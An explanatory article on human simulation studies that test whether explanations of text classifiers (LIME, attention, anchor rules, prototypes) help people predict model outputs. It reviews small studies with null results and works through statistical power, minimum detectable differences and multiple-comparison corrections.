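# Human simulation studies of text classifier explanations: small training sets, statistical power and null results

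## What the studies measure and how they are run

A human simulation study tests whether explanations of a machine learning model help people predict the model's outputs. Researchers show participants some inputs with the model's outputs and an explanation of each output, then ask them to predict the outputs for new inputs. If participants predict better after studying the explanations than after studying the same examples without them, they learned something about the model from the explanations. When the model is a text classifier and participants study only a few dozen examples, researchers often find no statistically significant difference between kinds of explanation. How much we can conclude from such a result depends on what the researchers measured and how they ran the sessions.

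### Text classifiers and explanations of their outputs

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set. The usual test case is film reviews, which the classifier labels "positive" or "negative", normally by computing a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability of "positive". Developers train the classifier on thousands of labelled reviews, adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs mostly match the labels. In *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), participants predicted the outputs of a classifier that labelled 93.5% of reviews correctly. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used one that labelled single sentences from reviews and was right about 81% of the time. In both cases, the network's internal numbers don't give a reader a usable explanation of why it labelled a particular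 text negative.

An explanation method is a procedure that tries to supply that account for a single output. The commonest format is highlighting. For a review that the classifier labels negative, the method might mark "poorly acted" and "slow-moving", and a participant sees the review, the output and the marked words. Five methods come up again and again:

- LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), makes many copies of the text with random words deleted, records the classifier's probability for each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with more weight on copies close to the original. The explanation is a short list of words with their weights in the linear model, though the list can change from one run to the next, an instability that *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes.
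- Attention weights come from inside the network: they are the shares, adding up to one, with which each word enters a later stage of the calculation. They make tempting highlights, but Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, took a negative review in which "waste" had a high weight, moved the weight to quite different words, and got essentially the same output.
- Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, starts at an empty baseline input (for text, zeros in place of the words), moves in a straight line to the real input, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word along the way. The contributions sum to the difference between the output on the real input and the output on the baseline.
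- Anchor rules are if-then statements. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, give the rule that if "not" and "bad" both appear, the classifier will output "positive" with a probability of at least 0.95.
- Prototypes are stored examples. The classifier compares a new text with them and outputs the class of the closest one, which then serves as the explanation; the film-review prototypes in *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* (2024) are short sentences about such things as acting, humor and storyline.

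These methods frequently disagree. When Pruthi and colleagues compared the top 10% of words chosen by each method, LIME and attention shared only 15% of their choices, while random picking would give 10%. Readers can't tell which method is right by looking at the highlights, because they can judge whether "poorly acted" is a sensible reason to call a review negative but not whether the classifier's output depended on it. This is the main reason to test explanations by prediction.

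### Simulatability and its two forms

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's outputs on new inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two ways to test it that ordinary people could do, avoiding the expense of recruiting experts, such as doctors to diagnose real patients with the model's help. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output from an input and an explanation, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and says what change to the input would produce a different output.

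Later researchers changed the second task. Hase and Bansal found it impractical to collect and score edits that participants invent, so they supplied the edits themselves and asked participants to predict the model's output on the edited text. In one item, the classifier had labeled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and participants had to predict its output on "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", which was also positive. The English is strange because a program made the edit by swapping words for near neighbors. Counterfactual simulation now usually means this version of the task. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, the predictor sees a question, a language model's answer and an altered question about the same passage, and predicts the new answer first without an explanation and then with one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations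 Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) likewise compares people's predictions before and after they see language models' explanations of their own answers.

The score in both tasks is simulation accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues call the model the teacher, T, and whoever learns to predict it the student, S. If f_T(x) is the teacher's output on an input x, and f_S(x) is the student's prediction of that output, then

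A(f_S, f_T) = E_x [ 1{ f_S(x) = f_T(x) } ]

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the prediction matches the output and 0 when it does not, and E_x is the average over inputs. A is therefore the expected share of inputs on which student and teacher agree. An experimenter can only estimate A from a limited number of test items. For example, a participant who matches the classifier on 14 of 20 reviews has an estimated simulation accuracy of 70%.

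The formula does not use the true label. If a review praises a film and the classifier outputs "negative", the participant who answers "negative" gets the point. Someone who ignores the classifier and labels each review correctly will therefore agree with a 93.5% accurate classifier 93.5% of the time. For this reason, both human studies used error-balanced samples, in which the classifier is wrong on half of the items.

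A single simulation accuracy is therefore weak evidence about an explanation method. The effect of explanations is measured as the accuracy of students who learned from examples with explanations minus the accuracy of students who learned from the same examples without them. Comparing two explanation methods means subtracting the accuracy students reach with one from the accuracy they reach with the other.

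### One session from start to finish

In the human study that Pruthi and colleagues ran, 30 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) each worked through 60 film reviews. In the learning phase, they saw 40 reviews with the classifier's output and some highlighted words, and tried to find patterns in the classifier's outputs. For example, it might tend to output "negative" whenever a review mentions boredom, even to deny it. In the test phase, they saw 20 new reviews without highlights and guessed the classifier's output for each. The experimenters divided the participants into three arms, or groups, each shown a different kind of explanation. One arm saw LIME highlights, another saw attention highlights, and the third saw highlights on randomly chosen words, which carry no information about the classifier.

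That design compares different people with each other. Hase and Bansal compared people with themselves. Their forward test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the outputs on 16 or 32 new items, depending on how much time they had.
3. They went back to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs on the same test items again.

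The first two steps serve as a no-explanation control, and the measure is the change in accuracy from step 2 to step 4. Participants could not look back at the learning examples while predicting, and some reported trouble remembering what they had noticed. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, though seeing the same 16 examples a second time might also help a little.

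Their counterfactual test had no separate learning phase. Participants saw an input, its true label and the model's output, then predicted the model's output on an edited version of the input. In the second round, they repeated the task with an explanation of the original output.

Some recent studies run the same kind of session without a human participant. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used a large language model instead, as an LLM simulator. The model received a description of the task, then examples with the classifier's outputs and sometimes explanations, then new inputs without outputs or explanations. The experimenters scored it with the same accuracy formula.

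### Why the test items come without explanations

In forward simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim first described it, a person sees an input with its explanation and must predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal point out that this often makes the task trivial. For instance, a LIME explanation includes a predicted probability, so the participant can read the answer from it.

Removing the number does not solve the problem. Pruthi and colleagues describe a trivial explanation that highlights the first word of a text when the classifier outputs one class and the second word when it outputs the other. If the first word stands for "negative", the highlight in "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the classifier labeled positive, would fall on "much". An attentive participant would work out this code within a few examples. If the highlights stayed on during the test phase,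 that participant could get every item right without knowing which words influence the classifier, and a worthless explanation method would rank first in the study. Hiding the highlights at test makes the code useless, so the participant has to rely on whatever they learned about the classifier itself in the learning phase.

Researchers use the term label leakage for this problem, in which the explanation reveals the output without conveying anything about how the classifier reached it. The first-word code is easy to spot, but other leaks are not. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that takes the classifier's output and picks the words in the text that are most typical of that label in the training data. On a negative review, it might well pick "waste" and "boring". This looks like a genuine explanation, but the procedure used nothing from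 the classifier except its output. Methods that people actually use to explain classifiers can leak too. *Don't be fooled* (2023) shows that a method that explains only the predicted class can leave out the features that favor other classes, and so make the predicted class look more likely than it is.

In the counterfactual test, participants can still see the explanations while they guess the model's output for an edited input. This is possible because the explanations are about the original input, whose output participants already know. Hase and Bansal chose the edits so that the output stayed the same only half the time, so knowing the original output doesn't help participants guess the new one.

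Leakage can also occur in the learning phase, for example when class names are hidden. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" to stop LLM simulators from solving the classification task directly. An "explanation" that only named the predicted class, such as "surgeon", then outscored every other concept-based method they tested, because it revealed what "Class_0" stood for. This leak does not affect the film-review studies, because their participants see the words "positive" and "negative" throughout the session.

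### The statistics

In a hypothetical study, two groups (called arms) of ten people predict a classifier's outputs on 20 reviews. The arm that studied explanations averages 70% correct and the arm without them averages 65%, a difference of 5 percentage points.

The *standard deviation* describes how widely individual scores spread around their average. Suppose it is 15 points in both arms, so a score of 55% or 85% in the first arm is not unusual.

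The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that results from studying a limited number of people. For the average of one arm, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of participants, which is 15/√10, or about 4.7 points. For the difference between the two arms, it is √(4.7² + 4.7²), or about 6.7 points.

A *95% confidence interval* is a range around the estimate, calculated with a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Here it runs from about −9 to +19 points.

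The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the true difference were zero. Here it is about 0.47. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. In a simple comparison like this one, that happens exactly when the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. A comparison that finds no significant difference is a *null result*.

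*Power* is the probability that a study finds a significant difference when a real difference of a stated size exists. If explanations added 10 points, this study would have about 29% power, so it would miss the effect about seven times in ten.

The *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest true difference that a study would find significant with a stated power, usually 80%. For the invented study it is about 20 points.

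The invented study found no significant difference, but this does not show that the true difference is zero. The study's interval includes a gain of 15 points, which would make the explanations very useful, and a loss of 5, which would make them harmful. The p-value of 0.47 is also not the probability that the explanations do nothing, because its calculation assumes that they do nothing. To argue that two kinds of explanation teach about equally well, a researcher needs an interval that contains only differences too small to matter.

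Hase and Bansal tested whether participants' ratings of the explanations were associated with correct predictions. For film reviews, they estimate with 95% confidence that moving from a rating of 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale is associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. This is a null result, and they caution that "we have not shown that there is no association". The interval still makes a change of 10 points per rating step implausible, which a reader could not have learned from "not significant" alone.

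## What small studies of text classifiers found

In four studies published between 2020 and 2026, researchers used 16 to 40 examples to teach people how a text classifier behaves, then measured how well they predicted its outputs on new texts. No explanation method produced a statistically significant improvement on text. The only significant effect of explanations was that students got worse at predicting the outputs of detectors of machine-written text after studying LIME explanations. All four studies had few people per explanation method, and they differ in ways that affect how much we can conclude from a null result.

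### The same people before and after explanations

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person. All had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, since some explanations involve probabilities. Each student worked with one explanation method and one of two datasets, and ten did a second session with a new method and dataset. Excluding two participants who failed a screening test on the instructions and a third who worked implausibly fast left 39 user tests. These produced 2,166 responses, 1,103 in the forward test and 1,063 in the counterfactual test. The five methods and two datasets made ten combinations, so a typical combination had only three or four user tests.

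One dataset was the film-review sentences. The other was tabular, meaning that each input is a row of facts about a person, and the classifier predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. Three of the methods were LIME, anchor rules and prototypes, and Hase and Bansal added two of their own:

- Decision Boundary edits the input step by step until the classifier's output flips, and shows the reader the steps. The classifier labeled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. The method changed "bittersweet" to "sappy", "form" to "link" and "rich" to "unique", at which point the output became negative.
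- Composite shows the other four kinds of explanation together, with only the last step of the Decision Boundary path.

Participants in the Prototype group predicted the outputs of a prototype-based classifier, which differed slightly from the one used for the other groups. The two text models were about equally accurate (80.6% and 80.9%), so the difference probably matters little.

Before seeing any explanations, participants correctly predicted the text classifier's output 62.7% of the time and the tabular classifier's 70.7% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. The 95% confidence interval is the change plus or minus the half-width, so for LIME on text it runs from −8.6 to +10.6.

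| Method | Change on text | 95% half-width | p | Change on tabular data | 95% half-width | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | 9.58 | .834 | +11.25 | 8.83 | .014 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | 9.43 | .704 | +5.01 | 8.58 | .234 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | 9.67 | .421 | +1.68 | 10.07 | .711 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 | 13.25 | .756 | +5.27 | 10.08 | .271 |
| Composite | +3.80 | 11.09 | .486 | +0.33 | 10.30 | .952 |

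On text, all five confidence intervals include both a loss of 5 points and a gain of 10, so we can't tell from these data whether any of the methods is harmful, useless or quite helpful. Hase and Bansal write that "given our wide confidence intervals, these results should be considered cautiously", and that some of the methods may improve simulatability even though the study didn't measure the effect precisely. The intervals are wide partly because Hase and Bansal deliberately showed the same items to everyone working with the same dataset, which makes the groups comparable but means that each extra session adds less information.

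LIME on tabular data is one of two significant results. The other is that Prototype explanations raised accuracy on counterfactual items by 9.53 points (half-width 8.55, p = .032) when the same responses were grouped by type of test instead of type of data. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them next to the input, as in the counterfactual test. In the forward test, where participants have to remember what they learned, the estimate for Prototype was −2.64 points (half-width 9.59), and no method had a significant effect.

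I would be careful with both positive results.

The two groupings together make twenty comparisons, so even if no explanation had any effect, about one would come out significant by chance. Neither grouping isolates forward simulation on text, because the text figures combine forward and counterfactual tests, and the forward-test figures combine text and tabular data.

Another weakness of before-and-after designs is that people who score badly in the first round through bad luck tend to do better in the second without any help. Hase and Bansal checked for this and found that the largest gains came from groups whose starting accuracy was above average or, in one case, within 1.15 points of average. Bad luck in the first round therefore probably doesn't explain these gains.

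Two of their counterfactual items show how an explanation can help with one text and fail with another. In the "Pretty much sucks" item, LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a negative weight to "sucks". The edit kept the two positive words and replaced "sucks" with the similar word "bothers", so a reader could work out that the output would stay positive. Among participants with LIME or Prototype explanations, correct predictions rose from three out of six to five out of six.

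Participants did less well on the "bittersweet" sentence, where only 7 of 13 responses were correct and no method raised accuracy above its level before the explanations. The edited version was "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the classifier's output changed to negative. The anchor rule for the original consisted of the single word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied once the edit removed that word. LIME's weights for five words were all below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91, which suggests that no small edit would matter.

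Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, applied a modified forward test to a harder kind of classifier, one that labels a document as written by a person or by a machine. Most people have little idea which features of a text distinguish the two. The participants were 36 students with a background in computer science, 27 of whom had never worked with explanation methods. Each saw one of three detectors and one of three explanation methods, so there were four people per combination and twelve per method.

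The explanation methods were LIME, anchor rules and SHAP, which scores each word by its average effect on the output across different combinations of words. Participants followed the four steps of Hase and Bansal's forward test, studying 18 documents and predicting the classifier's output on 18 others. The researchers chose the documents in pairs with similar explanations, one for learning and one for testing, so that what people learned from the first might apply to the second.

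With LIME, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 64.4% (p = .006). With anchor rules it went from 69.4% to 69.9% (p = 1.0), and with SHAP from 75.5% to 77.8% (p = .551). The paper's 13.12% drop for LIME is relative to the starting accuracy and equals 9.7 percentage points.

Some evidence suggests that this loss was real. Accuracy fell with LIME for all three detectors, by 11, 11 and 7 points, although none of these drops was significant on its own. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because the SHAP and anchor groups went through the same routine and did not get worse. LIME also did badly in an automated check. Schoenegger and colleagues joined human-written and machine-written sentences and looked at which word each method ranked highest. In 69% of cases, SHAP's top word came from a sentence of the class the detector had chosen, compared with 55% for LIME and 57% for random scores. People may therefore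 have learned the wrong things from LIME's explanations.

The p-value of .006 probably overstates the evidence, however. It comes from McNemar's test, which compares how many predictions changed from right to wrong with how many changed from wrong to right. The test assumes that all 216 pairs of predictions are independent, but they came from twelve people with 18 items each. If two or three of them became confused, many of the changes would have a common cause. Hase and Bansal allowed for this by resampling both participants and items when they calculated their intervals.

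A high accuracy score in this study also doesn't necessarily show that a participant learned anything about the detector. One detector was right on 99% of the 305 documents available, so it made about three errors, too few to fill half of an 18-item test. A participant could therefore predict that detector well just by being good at recognizing ChatGPT's style.

Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that none of the methods substantially improved people's predictions. They suggest the task may be part of the reason, because a film review contains obvious words of praise or complaint, while a detector may respond to subtle differences in word frequency or sentence construction.

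### Different people with different explanations

The 30 crowdworkers in the human study by Pruthi and colleagues averaged 68% accuracy in the LIME arm, 69% in the attention arm and 75% in the arm with random highlights.

None of the differences was significant. The p-value was 0.35 for random highlights against LIME, 0.14 for random against attention, and 0.87 for LIME against attention. The largest gap was about one and a half reviews per person on a test of 20, so these results do not show that real explanations made people perform worse.

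The 7-point gap has a larger p-value than the 6-point gap. If the arms were the same size, this means that scores varied more among people who saw LIME highlights than among those who saw attention highlights. Pruthi and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the large variance among workers in each arm.

The researchers chose attention because it was one of the best methods when they used models as students, and LIME because it is popular, even though it did poorly in that test. The human results neither confirm nor contradict that ranking. They conclude that explanations do not "definitively" help crowdworkers simulate text classifiers, which is weaker than saying that explanations don't help.

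Pruthi and colleagues speculate that the cause is people's difficulty in simulating a model from a few fixed examples. They make a similar point about Hase and Bansal's study, saying its participants trained on only 16 or 32 examples, but in the forward test the number of learning examples was always 16 and the number of test items varied. Pruthi and colleagues' own participants studied 40 examples and the differences were still not significant, though the study had too few people to show much about whether more examples help.

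They propose letting people query the model in future studies. Someone who suspects that the classifier outputs "negative" whenever a review mentions boredom could then try a sentence such as "I was never bored", instead of hoping that one of the fixed examples tests this.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, divided 200 crowdworkers into eight groups of 25. Six groups worked with the same classifier. Two of these saw no explanations, two saw highlighted words and two saw bar charts of word importance, and one group in each pair also had a box where participants could enter their own sentences. The other two groups saw no explanations and worked with versions of the classifier with added random noise. Everyone studied 20 short restaurant reviews with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its outputs for 20 new sentences. The classifier was wrong on half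 of the sentences in each set.

This classifier should have been unusually easy to learn. It looks up a positive or negative score for each word in a fixed list, adds up the scores, and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. The explanations are accurate by construction because they show how strongly each word counted, although they don't show in which direction. The errors also follow a pattern. The classifier labels "I do not like it!" negative but "I don't like it!" positive. The highlighting marks "not" and "like" in the first sentence, and only "like" in the second. A participant who noticed that contractions such as "don't" have no effect could correctly predict that the classifier would label "Wouldn't recommend." positive.

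Even so, neither the kind of explanation (p = .24) nor querying the classifier (p = .46) had a significant effect on accuracy. Among people who did not query the classifier, accuracy was about 5 points higher with highlights than with no explanations (standard error about 3 points, 95% interval roughly −1 to +11). Querying without explanations was associated with a gain of about 2 points (interval roughly −4 to +8). A moderate benefit from highlights is therefore still possible, and a large benefit from querying looks unlikely in this setting.

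Two features of the analysis make these estimates harder to interpret. First, about 21% of the people who had the query box never used it, and Schuff and colleagues counted them as non-interactive. Those who did use it may have been more motivated from the start, so the comparison is no longer purely between randomly assigned groups. Second, the statistical model adjusts for how predictable and trustworthy participants rated the classifier after the test. Explanations can change those ratings, so adjusting for them may remove some of the effect the study was meant to measure.

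In the experiment, random noise in the classifier's word scores made people's predictions significantly worse (p < .001 for each noise level against none). The experiment could therefore detect some effects on people's scores, even though its result for explanations was null.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, found higher simulation accuracy with explanations that group words under broader concepts. Their participants saw an explanation with each test item, so some of the gain could have come from explanations that gave away the output.

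### What participants thought of the explanations

Researchers often ask people whether an explanation is helpful, which is much easier than testing how well they predict the classifier's output. In these studies, people's answers were a poor indicator of how accurate their predictions were.

Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed "why the system thought what it did". On text, LIME got the highest average rating (4.78) and Decision Boundary the lowest (3.85). Higher ratings did not predict correct answers on either film reviews or tabular data. On tabular data, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points.

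The mismatch was greater with the detectors. Schoenegger and colleagues asked participants, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the explanations would help them predict the detector's behavior. LIME averaged 3.31, SHAP 2.84 and anchor rules 2.51. Participants rated LIME highest, although it was the only method after which their accuracy fell significantly.

In the restaurant-review study, people found the classifier more predictable with highlights than with bar charts (p = .010), although both formats contain the same information and people's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. Across all 200 participants, the correlation between how predictable the classifier seemed and how well people predicted it was only 0.05. Schuff and colleagues did find a positive association once they adjusted for trust, time spent and other factors, so people's sense that they can predict a classifier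 may be some indication of whether they can. Greater trust, however, was associated with lower accuracy.

A similar gap appears outside text classification. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 participants' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale after they read a language model's explanations, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Favorable ratings therefore can't compensate for a null result on accuracy.

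### The four studies side by side

The table shows the results for text. "Before and after" means that the same people predicted the same items twice. Changes are in percentage points.

| Study | Participants | Learning examples | Test items | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | 32 undergraduates, 39 tests including tabular data | 16 in the forward test | 16 or 32 | Before and after | Changes from −1.9 to +3.8, none significant |
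| Pruthi and colleagues | 30 crowdworkers in three arms | 40 | 20 | Random highlights | LIME 68%, attention 69%, random 75%; no significant difference |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | 36 students, about 12 per method | 18 | 18 | Before and after | LIME −9.7 (p = .006); anchor rules +0.5 and SHAP +2.3, not significant |
| Schuff and colleagues | 200 crowdworkers, 25 per group | 20 | 20 | Separate groups without explanations | No significant effect of explanation format (p = .24) or querying (p = .46) |

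## Working out the smallest difference a study could detect

How much a null result tells us depends on how large an effect the study could have missed, which is measured by the minimum detectable difference. Researchers rarely report it, but a reader can calculate it from the number of participants and the spread of their scores, or from a published confidence interval. It is between 13 and 19 percentage points for Hase and Bansal's five comparisons on text, and probably between 13 and 21 for Pruthi and colleagues' study. Most effects estimated on text are much smaller.

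### The formula for two arms

Suppose researchers compare two arms of n people each, and the standard deviation of individual scores is SD in both arms. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then SD × √(2/n).

The researchers will call the difference significant if their estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference D were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all repeated studies would land above that line and half below it, so power would be 50%. To reach 80% power, D has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, give the same figure: a study has 80% power when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. In symbols:

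D = (1.96 + 0.84) × SD × √(2/n)

This is the minimum detectable difference. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of people needed in each arm:

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² (SD / D)²

The terms have simple meanings:

- The 2 at the front is there because both averages are uncertain, so their errors add up.
- 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold. A stricter threshold makes it larger.
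- 0.84 comes from the choice of 80% power. For 90% power it would be 1.28.
- SD / D compares the spread of people's scores with the difference the researchers want to find. Because it is squared, looking for half the difference takes four times as many people.

Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* rounds 2 × 2.8² = 15.7 to 16, which gives n = 16 (SD / D)², or equivalently D = 4 SD / √n. This version is easy to use while reading a paper.

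The formula slightly understates the minimum detectable difference when the arms are very small, because it treats the standard deviation as known, although researchers have to estimate it from a handful of people. With ten people per arm, the formula gives 1.25 standard deviations. The t-distribution, which accounts for this uncertainty, gives about 1.3.

### Thirty crowdworkers in three arms

Pruthi and colleagues don't report how many of their 30 crowdworkers were in each arm or how widely the scores varied, so the following is a reconstruction that assumes ten people per arm.

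Luck alone makes scores on a 20-item test vary a lot. If every participant had a 70% chance of getting each item right, the standard deviation of their scores would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. Differences in skill would normally add to this variation.

The published p-values give a second estimate of the standard deviation. If they come from ordinary t-tests on arms of ten, the 7-point gap between random highlights and LIME, with p = 0.35, implies about 16 points. The other two comparisons imply about 13 (LIME against attention) and 9 (random against attention). These three figures don't agree well, so the arms may have been unequal or the researchers may have used another test. A standard deviation between 10 and 16 points still seems likely.

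The smallest difference the study could reliably detect was 1.3 standard deviations, which is about 13 points if the standard deviation was 10 and about 21 points if it was 16. On a 20-item test, people in one arm would have to get between two and a half and four more reviews right, on average, than people in the other.

The table shows how many people per arm the formula requires for smaller differences.

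| True difference | SD of 10 points | SD of 12 points | SD of 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 16 | 23 | 40 |
| 5 points | 63 | 90 | 161 |
| 3 points | 174 | 251 | 446 |

With a standard deviation of 12, a study with three arms would need about 270 people to detect a 5-point difference between any two arms, nine times as many as Pruthi and colleagues had. It would need about 750 to detect a 3-point difference. If attention highlights raised accuracy by 5 points compared with random ones, a study with ten people per arm would find a significant difference only about one time in seven.

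### Starting from a published confidence interval

Hase and Bansal compared people with themselves and showed everyone the same items, so their design doesn't fit the two-arm formula. Their published 95% confidence intervals already reflect the design and can be used instead. The standard error is the half-width of an interval divided by 1.96. The minimum detectable difference is 2.8 times the standard error, or about 1.43 times the half-width.

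| Method, on text | Half-width | Standard error | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 9.58 | 4.9 | 13.7 |
| Anchor | 9.43 | 4.8 | 13.5 |
| Prototype | 9.67 | 4.9 | 13.8 |
| Decision Boundary | 13.25 | 6.8 | 18.9 |
| Composite | 11.09 | 5.7 | 15.8 |

Participants started at 62.7% accuracy on text, so they got about 37% of the items wrong. Even the most precisely measured method would have had to eliminate more than a third of those errors for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting its effect. The largest improvement Hase and Bansal estimated on text was 3.8 percentage points.

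The true figures are probably somewhat worse, because resampling tends to produce intervals that are too narrow when a typical group has only three or four people. More responses also don't guarantee more precision. In the table, the Decision Boundary interval is much wider than the LIME interval, even though it is based on 230 responses and the LIME interval on 190.

The same calculation applies to the restaurant-review study by Schuff and colleagues. The standard error for highlights against no explanations was about 3 points, so the smallest difference the study could reliably detect was about 8 points. The estimated difference was about 5. Even with 200 participants, the study was too small to settle whether an effect of that size is real.

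A minimum detectable difference describes how small a difference a study could reliably detect, judged before seeing the data. Once the data are in, the confidence interval is more informative. For Decision Boundary on text, the interval runs from about −15 to +11 points, so a true gain of 15 points is implausible, even though the study had less than 80% power to detect one.

This calculation also differs from post-hoc power analysis, in which researchers calculate the power to detect the difference they observed, treating it as the true one. The result is little more than the p-value in another form. When p is just above 0.05, for example, the power calculated this way is always just below 50%. Gelman and Carlin add that researchers often use it to explain away nonsignificant results. The minimum detectable difference avoids the problem because it depends on the standard error and not on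 the observed difference. Readers can judge whether it is small enough by comparing it with effects that are plausible on other evidence.

### Why significant results from small studies tend to be too large

Low power also affects the results that reach significance. On tabular data, LIME's standard error was 4.5 points, so a change had to be at least 8.8 points to count as significant. If LIME really improves accuracy by 5 points, the study could find a significant improvement only when chance raised the estimate to 8.8 points or more, so any significant improvement it found would be an overestimate.

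Gelman (2017) compares the exaggeration in significant estimates to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder pays too much on average. Gelman and Carlin measure it with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power, but exaggeration becomes a problem once power falls below about 50%.

One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a study that reported a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different points in their menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Because polls move little during presidential campaigns, they consider 2 points a generous guess at the true difference. If the true difference were 2 points, a study of that design would have 6% power, its significant estimates would be 9.7 times too large on average, and 24% of them would point in the wrong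 direction.

The next table applies their method to LIME on tabular data, where Hase and Bansal found a gain of 11.25 points.

| If the true gain is | Chance of a significant result | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 10% | 10.9 | 3.6 |
| 5 points | 20% | 11.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 points | 60% | 12.9 | 1.3 |
| 15 points | 91% | 15.8 | 1.05 |

We would expect a significant estimate to be about 11 points whether the true gain is 3 points or 5, and an estimate of that size would not be surprising if the true gain were 10. The estimate therefore does little to distinguish between these possibilities, and anyone who plans a new study around a gain of 11 points could easily recruit too few people.

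The other significant result, a gain of 9.53 points for Prototype explanations on counterfactual items, is just above the 8.55 points needed for significance. If the true gain is 5 points, the study had about 21% power to detect it, and estimates that reached significance would average 11 points.

Some statisticians doubt that exaggeration ratios are very useful. Lakens and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, argue that researchers would do better to report the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that would have been significant, or to correct the estimate for bias. Researchers can calculate the critical effect size without guessing the true effect. For a single comparison, it is the half-width of the confidence interval, which is 8.83 points for LIME on tabular data. Both approaches lead to the same caution here, because a study in which only gains of about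 9 points or more would be significant can't reliably estimate a smaller gain.

### Twenty comparisons from one set of responses

Hase and Bansal's twenty comparisons count each response twice, once by type of data and once by type of test. For example, when someone given LIME explanations predicted the classifier's output for an edited film review, the answer counted toward both LIME on text and LIME on counterfactual items.

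If no explanation method had any effect, the chance of at least one false positive in ten independent comparisons would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty it would be about 64%. The figure for this study is probably in between, since the two groupings overlap.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For twenty comparisons, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.0025, well below the p-values of the two significant results (.014 and .032). The correction is stricter than necessary when comparisons overlap, but neither result is significant even when fewer comparisons are counted. The threshold is 0.01 if we count only the five methods on tabular data for LIME, or only the five methods on counterfactual items for Prototype.

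Hase and Bansal mention no correction for multiple comparisons and describe both results as clear improvements. After a correction, they look more like leads for a follow-up study. A substantial benefit from LIME on tabular data remains quite possible, because its ordinary 95% interval runs from 2.4 to 20.1 points and the interval corrected for twenty comparisons runs from about −2.4 to +24.9.

The loss with LIME in Schoenegger and colleagues' study would still be significant after correcting for their three explanation methods, since three times .006 is .018, but the original p-value of .006 was probably too low.

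Correcting for multiple comparisons makes null results even less informative. At a threshold of 0.0025, the 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.02, and the minimum detectable changes on text in Hase and Bansal's study rise from 13–19 points to 19–26. To detect the original changes, a study would need almost twice as many people. The increase is smaller for a study like Pruthi and colleagues', with three arms and three possible pairs, which would need about 120 people per arm instead of 90 to detect a difference of 5 points. Researchers can reduce the number of extra people needed by deciding in advance which few comparisons matter most.

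### How many people researchers usually recruit

Small samples were common in language-processing research when the first of these studies appeared. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined experiments in which people rated the output of language systems. It covered 117 comparisons between a new system and the best existing one, taken from 41 papers at a major 2019 conference. In 69% of the experiments, people rated 100 items or fewer, and in 57%, three people rated each item. Many papers left out basic details, and for 28% of the experiments, Card and colleagues couldn't find out how many people had taken part.

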